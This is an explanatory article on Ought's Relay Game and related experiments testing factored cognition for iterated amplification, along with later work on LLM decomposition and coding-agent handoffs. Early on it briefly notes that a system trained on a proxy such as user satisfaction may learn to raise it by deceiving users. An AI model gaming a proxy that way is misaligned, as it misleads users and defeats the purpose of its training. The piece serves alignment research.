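# Ought's Relay Game: testing factored cognition with ten-minute workers

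## Amplification, HCH and the idea of a relay

The Relay Game was an experiment in group problem-solving that Ought, a research non-profit, ran between September and November 2018. Volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require some mathematics and a short computer program. Each volunteer took a ten-minute turn on a problem, then left notes and code for the next person, usually a stranger, who continued the work. The turns on one problem form a chain. Players started forty problems and solved four.

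Ought wanted to explore factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a complex thinking task by splitting it into small sub-tasks done by workers who lack the full context. Carmakers already divide labour this way, giving the battery to one team and the steering to another, and few of their engineers understand the whole car. It is much less clear whether thinking can also be divided, and into pieces as short as ten minutes. The question matters to AI safety because a proposal by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI and a member of Ought's board, depends on the answer.

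### Amplification and distillation

Training a machine-learning system requires a training signal, which tells the system how well it is doing. A computer can work out who won a game of Go, and a person can supply the right label for a photograph. Neither method works for designing a city's transit system, because the task is too large for one person to perform or judge, and the results take a decade to come in. If developers instead use an easily measured proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, the system may learn to raise it by deceiving users.

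Christiano gets around this by building the signal for large tasks out of signals for small ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) formalized the procedure, which involves a human expert H and a model X and runs as follows.

1. H receives a question Q. Before answering, H puts a sub-question Q₁ to a copy of X and gets back an answer A₁. H repeats this a fixed number of times, k, and then composes an answer A to the original question. The group of H and the copies of X is Amplify^H(X).
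2. A helper model H′ studies the transcripts of these sessions (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A) and learns to predict which sub-questions H asks and how H combines the replies. This spares the human from sitting through every example.
3. H′ and X together answer a large supply of fresh questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers until it can give directly the answers that the group reached by delegation.

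In amplification, a weak but trusted worker becomes more capable by delegating parts of a task to many copies of itself, or of a model that imitates it. In the last step, distillation, a single model learns to reproduce what the group does, so that the process can repeat starting from a more capable model.

At first X answers at random, and the group is no better than H alone. X then learns the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those answers in turn, and so on. At every stage the group is modestly better than X, and X is trained to match it. If all goes well, the final model approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H. The model need not break questions into parts itself, since training uses the decomposition only to generate examples.

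OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that people can split a task into smaller ones and can do the smallest ones themselves. It gives the example of defending a computer network. A person can break that job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The smallest tasks are ones a person can do directly, such as deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

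### Why short stretches of work

Training by imitation takes many examples. A developer can record thousands of people working for ten minutes, but could hardly collect a handful of ten-year records. Short pieces of work are also easier to inspect. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the page that introduced the project, argues that the only concrete way to turn thinking into training data is to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts.

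Amplification also has a safety motive. A model that closely imitates a person working for ten minutes behaves in familiar human ways, which makes it easier to trust than a system that has found its own method of getting a high score. But the model is also no more capable than a person with ten minutes. Amplification is meant to produce a more capable system that is still easy to trust.

The drawback is that everything people ordinarily learn over months or years has to come from combining short stretches of work. If hard tasks can't be done this way, the amplified system might be trustworthy but too weak to matter. Developers would then have a strong incentive to build AI in ways that give less assurance about what it would do. Factored cognition therefore matters mainly for whether amplification can compete. Whether the amplified system keeps the good intentions of the worker it started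 from is a separate problem, and ten-minute programming turns provide little evidence about it.

Tasks do not have to split efficiently to be useful for training. Christiano and colleagues argued that ten agents working together still provide a useful signal if they do only ten per cent better than one. The copies also do not have to work at the same time, since each can start when the one before it has finished. A chain of ten-minute workers that takes five times as long as one programmer working straight through would be a poor way to write software, but amplification could still use it for training if the chain gets further than a single ten-minute worker would. However, the scheme requires that adding more workers continues to help.

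The 2018 paper could not settle whether such a point exists. Its experiments covered five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network, and a hand-written algorithm replaced the human. Amplification learned the tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers, and needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm per task, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But the splitting was straightforward by design, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". Testing that required experiments with people. In Wiblin and Harris's *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (2019), a podcast interview, Christiano listed such experiments among the main kinds of work that alignment needed, and named Ought as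 the group that had focused on them. He wanted to learn from them, among other things, whether people can break questions into others that are at least slightly easier.

### HCH

Amplification has an idealised end point, which Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The definition, which he first posted in January 2016, appears on the forum LessWrong under his user name, in a post by paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*. Take a person, Hugh, who has access to a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question Q exactly as Hugh would answer Q if Hugh had access to that same machine. In symbols:

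HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q, given that Hugh can consult HCH.

So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies in turn. An example that Christiano used for a single step of amplification also serves as a very small HCH tree:

```
Hugh: Which is more water-soluble, table salt or table sugar?
│
├── Copy 1: How do you quantify water-solubility?
│           Answer: by how much dissolves in a fixed quantity of water
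│
├── Copy 2: How much table salt dissolves in a litre of water?
│           Answer: 360 grams
│
└── Copy 3: How much table sugar dissolves in a litre of water?
            Answer: 2 kilograms

Hugh's answer: sugar, by a factor of about six
```

If Copy 3 doesn't know the figure, it could open its own branches, asking one copy for the solubility in another unit and another copy to convert it. None of the copies below Hugh needs to know that anyone is comparing salt with sugar.

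The definition refers to itself, and readers of the post asked how the recursion ever stops. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, it never stops, and no copy of Hugh does any work. A commenter, Vaniver, described a policy that avoids this, in which Hugh answers whatever he can and splits a question only when it is too complicated for him. Hugh can also send down a record of how far the splitting has gone, in case the questions run in a circle, and a copy that gets nowhere can report this to the level above. paulfchristiano conceded that if the questions do run in a circle, the definition no longer picks out a single process, and some of the processes that fit it may be bad.

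The link to amplification is close. paulfchristiano's *Capability amplification* (2019) starts from an empty policy ∅, which does nothing. Amplifying it once gives ∅⁺, which is the human working alone. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, the human with access to ∅⁺, and each further round adds a level. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point very similar to HCH. If that fixed point cannot do a task, no number of rounds will produce a policy that can. Christiano calls such a barrier an obstruction. It divides the possible policies into a weaker and a stronger set, such that no amount of amplification carries a policy from the weaker set into the stronger.

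Christiano's definition of HCH sets no limit on how long Hugh thinks. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, proposed treating HCH as a family of processes with two parameters, the human h and the time t that each copy has. When t is small, each copy does very little thinking, but the copies together do a vast amount. Ought's own thought experiment gives a person fifteen minutes and up to 100 fast assistants, each a copy of that person with the same fifteen minutes. One level of 100 assistants does about 25 hours of work. If each assistant has 100 more, the total passes 2,500 hours. Researchers disagree about how much such a tree of assistants could achieve.

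### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought stated its central claim in a stronger and a weaker form. In a draft account of the relay, it hypothesized that people can accomplish any cognitive task by splitting it into ten-minute pieces. In the version published on LessWrong in 2020, Ought wrote that its research "explores whether" people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into sub-tasks that are self-contained, interpretable and easier than the original. Because the draft hypothesis covers every task and fixes the length of each piece, one task that people couldn't accomplish this way would refute it. The published version poses a research question, which would remain open even after many failures.

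Both versions rely on self-contained sub-tasks, which someone can do without knowing the larger task they serve. For a hard physics problem, one such sub-task might be evaluating an integral, which a person could do without having seen the problem or even knowing that it concerns physics. This is a severe requirement, because in nearly all real collaborations everyone knows what the team is trying to do, and people constantly use that knowledge to notice that a result looks wrong or that a colleague has asked for the wrong thing.

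### Relay programming

Buck Shlegeris, who later co-wrote the 2018 paper, came up with the game. In November 2017 he had been reading Christiano's writing on amplification and thought the idea would convert almost directly into a game, which he called relay programming.

Shlegeris used the example of Project Euler's problem 62, which asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, counting itself. The smallest cube with exactly three such arrangements is 41063625 (345 cubed), whose digits also make 56623104 (384 cubed) and 66430125 (405 cubed). He picked the problem because he did not know how to solve it. He doubted that he would get far in ten minutes, but was 75 per cent confident of solving it in five hours. The game would show whether thirty separate ten-minute turns could achieve as much as those five hours.

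In Shlegeris's version, the chain runs by email. The first player receives the problem and has ten minutes to write the message that the second player will receive. He imagined the players keeping a stack of tasks at the top of the growing email. An early player who sees three plausible approaches might add four tasks. Three would be to investigate one approach each and summarise how promising it looks, and the fourth would be to read the summaries and pursue the best approach. The fourth could include an instruction for whoever gets stuck to write down what happened and go back to the summaries. If the stack ran out with the problem unsolved, the next player would draw lessons from the attempt and start again. Shlegeris compared this to continuation-passing style, a programming style in which each function receives, along with its data, an instruction about what to do next.

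The cubes problem also shows what a good handover could look like. One way to solve it is to sort the digits of every cube and look for five cubes that give the same string. A player who sees this could ask the next player to write a function that sorts the digits of a number. This sub-task is self-contained because the next player doesn't need to know about the cubes, but noticing that sorting helps is harder to delegate.

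Shlegeris left open how much splitting the work would slow people down, and how this would vary with the length of a turn. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, and two-week turns much easier than ten-minute ones. He also expected the slowdown to depend on the task. The visible part of a web application can often be built in an obvious order, and he guessed that a relay would take less than twice as long, at least if the players wrote code in a similar style. Translating a complicated sentence into idiomatic French seemed hopeless in ten-minute turns if the players had to learn the language as they went, but he thought this example unfair because the task would take him a long time under any rules. He thought a better example would be a task that normally takes an hour but becomes far harder in the game, and he asked readers to suggest some.

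### The rules as Ought ran them

Ben Goldhaber led the project at Ought, built the software and oversaw the games, with input from Owain Evans, another member of Ought's board, and the rest of the team. A shared workspace replaced Shlegeris's email. Players chose a question from a dashboard and got a Google document for notes and a code editor in the browser. The first player saw only the Project Euler problem. After ten minutes, the next player took over the document and the code. The chain ended when someone computed the correct answer. Project Euler's website checks answers automatically, so nobody had to judge the solutions.

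One of the simpler puzzles of this type is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for each of its problems, or two to nine turns, and expected the relay to be substantially slower.

Apart from the time limit, players could organise themselves as they liked. Ought explained in its December 2018 progress report that this was deliberate. Its other web app, Mosaic, required participants to work through a tree of questions and sub-questions, whereas the relay was meant to show what strategies people would come up with without that structure.

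The rules therefore did not require self-contained sub-tasks. Every player could read the whole problem and everything that earlier players had left behind. Ought relied on the time limit to make players factor the problem. Understanding a complex problem could take up the full ten minutes, so a player who wanted to contribute would have to pick up a smaller job that someone earlier in the chain had prepared. The players, most of them new to the game, had to prepare these jobs within the same ten minutes.

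## What the chains produced and why many stalled

Ought reported the results twice, with slightly different totals. *Foundations*, its December 2018 progress report, states that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts, or turns, on 40 problems, spending about 47 hours in all. A longer account that Ought posted on LessWrong in July 2020 gives 103 volunteers and 48 hours. Both report four solved problems. The first lists 25 problems with at least five attempts, while the second lists 25 with more than five people. Since 281 ten-minute turns come to just under 47 hours, most players must have used nearly all of their time.

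### How long the relay took

Ought published times for ten of the forty problems, including all four that players solved, along with estimates of how long one person working alone would need.

| | Time spent in the relay | Estimated time for one person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four solved problems | 240 minutes | 141 minutes | 1.7 |
| Six unsolved problems | 1,230 minutes, unfinished | 255 minutes | more than 4.8 |

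On the solved problems, the relay took about 1.7 times as long as one person would. Because this ratio counts only successes, it makes a method that interrupts everyone's train of thought every ten minutes look better than it is. For example, if a chain ran into trouble and would have needed 300 minutes to finish, but people stopped joining after 200, those 200 minutes were counted in the second row and did not affect the ratio in the first.

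The ratio in the second row is a lower limit. Players stopped before anyone had the answer, so finishing would have taken longer, and some chains might never have finished.

Both ratios also depend on the solo estimates, and Ought did not run a controlled comparison with people working alone. For Prize Strings, one of the four solved problems, the estimate was 27 minutes. In *Project Euler problem 191*, Somers (2011) describes solving the same puzzle alone in seven to ten hours, at least fifteen times as long. Somers was a self-described "dabbler" and guessed that someone with plenty of practice could do it in under an hour. Even so, the choice of solo programmer could change the ratio by far more than the two rows differ.

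Ought therefore concluded only that a relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than ordinary work on Project Euler problems. It did not conclude that a relay is much less efficient, and it thought that players might improve as they learned to split problems and coordinate.

Four solved problems out of forty can look like stronger evidence against splitting up the work than it is. The ten problems in the table used 1,470 of the roughly 2,820 minutes that people played. The other thirty, all unsolved, shared the remaining 1,350 minutes, an average of 45 minutes each, or four to five turns. Ought expected a single person to need about that long. Many of these thirty chains probably ended because too few people took a turn, so they provide little evidence about whether the work could be split.

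### Three chains

Prize Strings took three turns. A school gives a prize to every child who is late at most once and never absent three days in a row. Each child's record is a string with one letter per day, for on time, absent or late. Over four days there are 81 strings, of which 43 win a prize. The puzzle is to find how many win over 30 days.

There are about 200 trillion strings of that length, too many to list quickly. Somers first tried to count the losing strings and subtract them, but kept counting some of them twice. The solution was to build the strings one day at a time. Which letters can come next depends only on whether the string already contains a late day and whether it ends in zero, one or two absences, so there are six groups of winning strings. A program calculates how many strings move from each group to another when a day is added, and repeats the calculation until day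 30.

This suits a relay well because one player can describe the six groups and the rules for moving between them in a short note, and the next player can write the code. The puzzle also comes with a test, because a correct program must give 43 for four days. The players built quickly on each other's work and got the right answer.

Thirteen turns on another puzzle produced a near miss. Project Euler's *A Scoop of Blancmange* (2009) concerns a lumpy curve made by adding up ever smaller zigzags:

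y = s(x) + s(2x)/2 + s(4x)/4 + …

Here s(x) is the distance from x to the nearest whole number. The task is to find how much of the area under the curve lies inside a certain circle, to eight decimal places. The players' answer was off by 0.00000001, one unit in the last place. They had evidently understood the problem and found a method that worked, and the miss was most likely due to a small numerical error, perhaps in rounding. Project Euler accepts only exact answers, so Ought counted the chain as unsolved. Seven people also made significant progress on a problem called Empty Chairs, improving a mathematical solution step by step, but did not finish it.

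The longest chain had 41 players and used about one in seven of all the turns in the experiment. Its problem, which Ought called Pandigital Step Numbers, is listed on Project Euler as *Step Numbers*. In a step number, each digit differs from the next by one, as in 45656. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9 at least once. The task is to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that are both.

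The usual method resembles the one for Prize Strings. Brumme (2017), in *Problem 178*, builds each number digit by digit and tracks the current digit, how many digits are left, and which digits have already appeared. The program records the digits that have appeared in a bitmask, a row of ten on-off switches with one for each digit. It turns on the switch for each digit it uses, including the first, and counts a completed number only if all ten switches are on.

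The players' code left the first digit's switch off. This mistake means a number counts only if its first digit appears again later, so the total comes out too low. The error was in a single line and was still there when the last player finished. Ought thought it probably contributed to the failure, and that the problem's size and complexity made the bug hard to find in ten minutes.

A small test could have exposed it. The only ten-digit number that is both pandigital and a step number is 9876543210. Its 9 appears only at the start, so code with this bug would miss the number and give a count of zero. The puzzle's text doesn't include a worked count like the 43 for Prize Strings, so someone in the chain would have had to think of the test. They could then have handed it on as a self-contained sub-task, counting the qualifying ten-digit numbers by hand and comparing the result with the program's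 output. Without such a test, a player looking for the bug had to understand both the mathematics and everyone else's code.

### Time lost to reading

Many players had little time left after reading what earlier players had written. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes, so the player could not even rephrase the problem for the next person. On other problems, the player understood the task quickly and could follow the solution so far.

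This player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step. One of the problems about prime numbers needed a fast function to check whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the full problem. Factored cognition requires sub-tasks like this, and the players arrived at this one without any rule telling them to.

A simple model shows how much orientation time matters. It is an illustration and does not come from Ought's data. Let T be the length of a turn and r the orientation time, both in minutes. Each turn then contains T − r minutes of useful work, and the chain takes longer than uninterrupted work by a factor of

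slowdown = T / (T − r).

| Length of turn (T) | Orientation time (r) | Useful work per turn | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 times |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 5 times |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | no progress |
| 30 | 8 | 22 | about 1.4 times |

A relay slows sharply as the time players spend reading to get oriented approaches the length of the turn. In a ten-minute turn, increasing the reading from five minutes to eight cuts the working time from five minutes to two, so the relay takes two and a half times as long. With ten minutes of reading, it stops altogether. Eight minutes of reading would hardly be a problem for players with half-hour turns. Because the slowdown is so steep near the limit, a relay that fails with ten-minute turns could work well with slightly longer ones.

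If reading were the only overhead and Ought's solo estimates were right, players in the solved chains would have spent about four minutes of each turn getting oriented, and players in the unsolved ones about eight or more. Those figures are plausible, but the model omits much of what went wrong. A bug can make a chain of any length fail, as happened with Step Numbers. A player who is close to an insight when time runs out may not manage to write it down, and the next player may never have it. Writing notes also takes time. On the other hand, players may get faster with practice, and a newcomer may find it easier to drop a bad approach than someone who, like Somers, has spent hours on it.

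The model also treats orientation time as fixed, but it probably grows as notes accumulate. Suppose the first player needs two minutes to read the problem, and each turn adds half a minute of reading for the next player. The seventeenth player would then spend all ten minutes reading. The first sixteen players would have done 68 minutes of useful work, and further players could add nothing unless someone shortened the notes. Without that, the chain could solve a one-hour problem but not a two-hour one. This limit would be much worse for amplification than a constant slowdown, because extra workers would stop helping.

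### Habits that helped

Players found several ways to keep reading time down. In early games they began marking their notes with square brackets and crossed-out text to show others what to read and what to skip. Ought also found it useful to keep a task list that separated good next steps from tasks that still needed to be made more concrete. It recommended tests for sub-problems so that players could rely on earlier code without reading all of it.

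Another useful habit was to spend part of a turn preparing for the next player, by restating the problem in simpler terms and organising the notes. Some players spent whole turns on this. When the document for a problem about prime triples became messy, several people cleaned it up and wrote down clear next steps. In at least one document, players proposed making this a regular job.

In the model, the chain quickly recovers the time spent tidying. Suppose tidying cuts orientation from eight minutes to five. Each later player then does five minutes of useful work instead of two. The player doing the tidying also has to read the old notes first, so tidying might take three turns. The chain would lose six minutes of useful work, which the next two players would make up.

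The prime triples problem remained unsolved even with tidying, which also requires players to resist the natural wish to solve the puzzle themselves. Ought observed that a group does well when players make small contributions and improve the next player's position, and that people usually needed several attempts to get a feel for this.

Ben Goldhaber, who ran the games, drew two further lessons from watching them. Players needed software that let them hide details so the next person saw only what mattered. They also did better when they decided what a sub-task should return before working out how to do it. For the primality test, that means agreeing that the function takes a number and returns yes or no. The person writing it then knows when they are done, and others can use it without reading the code.

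These habits seem sensible, but nobody compared chains that used them with chains that didn't. Ought wrote at the time that it had learned nothing substantial about which ways of splitting problems were most promising. After its next experiments, Ought reported in *What we do and why* (2019) that good strategies don't emerge on their own when participants simply play to win.

### Who played, and on which problems

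Several features of the games could have caused failures even if the problems were easy to split. Players differed greatly in skill, and Ought noted that some could not have solved these problems alone. When a chain with such players failed, it was hard to tell whether splitting the work was to blame. Most players were also strangers, so they could not judge how far to trust the code they received, and earlier players sometimes introduced bugs.

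Few players got much practice. The average was under three turns each, and most people played fewer because a small group did much of the work. Many probably stopped before they learned to work for the next player. Using forty problems made this worse by spreading the experienced players thinly, and each problem got only seven turns on average.

The problems were not equally hard either. Project Euler publishes how many of its users have solved each one, and in November 2026 every problem the relay solved had more solvers than any problem it failed to solve.

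| Problem | Published | Solved in the relay | Project Euler users who have solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting Summations | 2004 | Yes | 35,221 |
| Reversible Numbers | 2007 | Yes | 20,107 |
| Palindromic Sums | 2006 | Yes | 16,731 |
| Prize Strings | 2008 | Yes | 8,807 |
| Step Numbers | 2008 | No | 4,485 |
| Prime Triplets | 2008 | No | 3,507 |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 2009 | No | 2,348 |
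| Prime Triples and Geometric Sequences | 2015 | No | 2,174 |
| Chinese Leftovers (probably the first of two with this name) | 2015 | No | 1,623 |
| Maximum Length of an Antichain | 2012 | No | 1,065 |

People have had longer to solve the older problems, but that does not explain the whole gap. Step Numbers came out three months before Prize Strings but has about half as many solvers. Prime Triplets, which came out five weeks after Prize Strings, has 40 per cent as many. The players may simply have solved the easier puzzles, which they might also have solved alone.

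Ought's time estimates hardly reflect this difference, averaging 35 minutes for the solved problems and about 43 for the unsolved ones. If the estimates for the harder problems were too low, the ratio of 4.8 exaggerates how badly the relay did on them.

By December 2018, Ought had begun running games with small, fixed teams to deal with differences in skill, lack of trust and lack of practice. Its 2020 account gives no separate results for these teams. Goldhaber later said the relay had not been particularly informative about the larger question, since the trouble could have come from the problems, the teams or the software. Ought decided not to continue the relay for the time being.

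## Ought's later experiments and tests with language models

While the relay was running, Ought also tested a stricter form of factored cognition with Mosaic, its app for question trees. Each question in the tree has its own workspace, and participants see one workspace at a time. They can answer the question, or write sub-questions for other people and build on the replies. Unlike a relay player, someone using Mosaic might see only a small sub-question, without knowing what it was for.

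### Ninety seconds per question

Ought (2018) reported on the first sessions alongside the relay. In November and December 2018 it held seven one-hour sessions online, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six sessions, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American university entrance test. They generally had 90 seconds per workspace.

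Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, about twelve times as long. The relay took 1.7 times as long as one person on the problems it solved. The shorter turns probably explain much of the difference. In the simple model of orientation time, a twelvefold slowdown would leave only seven or eight seconds of useful work in every 90. Because the sessions lasted an hour, participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted.

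Ought still thought the same people could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

The sessions changed Ought's mind about time limits. The ninety-second limit forced people to split questions up, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the task needlessly hard. Ought came to prefer limiting the number of characters that each workspace could take in and send out, for example to 400. A character limit keeps workers from seeing much of the wider task, which is the condition that factored cognition is about, but lets them think for as long as they need. The relay's time limit cut thinking short and didn't restrict which notes a player could open.

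Ought also introduced oracles to get through more of each tree. Oracles are participants with full background information and no time limit. They directly answer the sub-questions that people could clearly split further, so that the other participants can spend their time on those where this is uncertain. With oracles, the result depends on someone correctly judging which sub-questions people could split.

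### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation, which splits up the work of producing an answer, to factored evaluation, which splits up the work of judging one. In a generation experiment, a participant might have to list all the nouns in a sentence. In the evaluation version, the participant picks the better of two proposed answers.

One of Ought's four reasons was that there is little point in using decomposition to reproduce good answers that experts or machine-learning systems can already give, provided someone can check them. Another was that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku.

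Another reason was the size of the trees, since any interesting task needed an enormous number of sub-questions. Oracles could stand in for whole branches, but Ought would still have to choose which branches to test. It could leave that choice to adversaries, who win by finding a place where decomposition fails. However, an experiment with experts and adversaries is already close to factored evaluation.

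The last reason was that developers can train a system by using judgements that one answer is better than another as a reward. A system can also imitate a record of people producing an answer, but unlike those judgements, the record does not show how bad an imperfect imitation is.

Ought's new experiments used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what the reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it offered rival answers. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question also got an honest and a malicious answer, and a new judge had to choose between them in the same way. Each line of questioning ended when a judge chose an answer without asking any questions. The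 experts could not misquote the review, so its text was the only thing every judge could rely on.

By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on one tree for over two months, completing 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions, and never answered the original question. Ought then tried a version in which the two experts agreed to explore a single path through the tree and conceded everything else. A malicious expert could also win because one judge misread a question. Ought began giving the same sub-task to several people and combining their answers by vote. It also decided to have its own staff design the strategies and test them on single-layer trees.

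### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought (2020) then tested judges on finished arguments about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An Ought employee read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The same person built the best case for the claim, and someone else chose quotations to rebut it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step was to hold.

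The arguments came in three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations, and different judges assessed different steps. An argument passed only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments. At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their estimates using a percentile and a threshold. For example, with the 25th percentile and a 50 per cent threshold, a step passes if the estimate a quarter of the way up from the lowest is above 50 per cent.

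| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | Share of true claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Ought fitted these settings after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping over 80 per cent of accepted claims true. Other settings gave worse results. At depth 2, accuracy was 0.67 with the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29 per cent, 0.59 with the 25th percentile and 50 per cent, and 0.55 with the median and 75 per cent. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

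Splitting the evaluation therefore helped somewhat, but the experiment provides almost no evidence that deeper trees help more. The gap between depths 1 and 2 is the difference between 34 correct verdicts out of 49 and 33 out of 51. Judges of the top step at depth 2 could also read more text than judges at depth 1.

Many of the mistakes came from missing context. Let S be a false claim, q a quotation that seems to support it, and t the full review. In many cases Ought found the pattern

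P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

One claim stated that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. The evidence for this, such as a mention that one character was a college graduate, was scattered across the review and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal, so the judge needed more context than the step appeared to require.

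Evans (2020) announced the results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about. Ought had finished this line of work at the end of 2019 and gone on to build Elicit, a software tool that first helped people make forecasts and later became a research assistant for reading scientific papers.

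Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session from August 2022, gives part of the explanation. Choosing a suitable task had felt about as hard as choosing the right way to split it. When an experiment failed, Ought could not tell whether decomposition had failed or the task was a poor test, a difficulty much like the one it had with the relay. Ought meant Elicit to settle the choice of task by serving real users. Elicit still relied on factored cognition. For example, it could break down the question of whether a medical trial was double-blind into whether the participants knew which treatment they had received, then whether there was a placebo, and eventually whether a particular paragraph mentioned one.

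### A million steps planned in advance

Language models can now do the work of the human participants, at a scale that Ought could not have afforded. The early attempts were modest. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2 to break questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last into parts, and to look those up on Google. The system answered about 30 per cent correctly. EleutherAI, a research group, later tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic. On the simplest expressions, the model was right 66 per cent of the time when it followed worked examples step by step and 15 per cent when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, the figures were 17 and 2 per cent. On word problems, where the model also had to work out what to calculate, it did no better than chance, even when given worked solutions as examples.

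In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took decomposition much further. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs need 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, made each move. The model received a general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position, which went to the next call.

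A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes along the way. Meyerson and colleagues therefore repeated each step until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p, errors are independent, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of completing s steps without an error is

P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

With p = 0.999 and 20 discs, a lead of two votes gives a 35 per cent chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9 per cent. The experiment used a lead of three, discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, and solved the puzzle without error. The relay had no such protection, and if several players had independently written the faulty line in the Step Numbers program, they might well have noticed the bug.

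But the puzzle is unusually easy to split, because the next worker can see everything that matters about the previous moves from the position of the discs. Meyerson and colleagues also chose the decomposition themselves, defining a step as one move and putting the strategy into every prompt. They wrote that they were testing execution, not insight. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, models proposed the splits and voted on them, with promising results. Meyerson and colleagues left open whether some important problems can't be split at all.

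### Coding agents that take over from each other

Software developers now face the relay's handover problem in practice. A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs programs, can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long project may need many sessions. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much work a new agent must do to get oriented. They interrupted an agent at 181 points during work on 75 real software issues and had other agents take over with different amounts of information. They tested three models as successors, for a total of 2,172 runs. The table shows the results for runs in which both agents used the same model, Qwen.

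| What the new agent received, besides the code | Median actions and tool responses | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 46.4% |
| Full log of the earlier work | 41 | 52.5% |
| Summary in prose | 53 | 51.4% |
| Notes with fixed headings | 55 | 50.8% |

Good notes nearly halved the work but only slightly raised the share of issues solved, and the increase was not statistically significant for two of the three models. The full log saved the most effort, but the opening prompt then had a median length of 87,000 characters, almost nine times the length with notes. A relay player could not have read that much in ten minutes. Organised notes have an advantage when length is held equal. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) gave six models either the end of the earlier transcript or a structured summary of the same length. The summary helped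 all six find the relevant code, and five of them scored higher on average with it when continuing other unfinished work.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much longer chain. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. Each session started in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier ones, and the agents spent significant time orienting themselves. Carlini told them to keep detailed notes and progress files. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system.

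The agents mostly chose their own next tasks but relied on Carlini's tests to show them what still needed work. With hundreds of failing tests, each agent could pick a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large task, so the agents all got stuck fixing the same bug and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler, GCC, handle most of the files, so that each agent could look for faults in a different small set. GCC served much the same purpose as an oracle in Mosaic, and a person had to think of using it. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, much as relay players had introduced bugs into each other's code.

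The project shows that workers who start afresh can build something large, but it tests factored cognition only loosely, because every agent could read all the code and knew the overall goal. There was also no comparison with a single agent attempting the same job without interruption.

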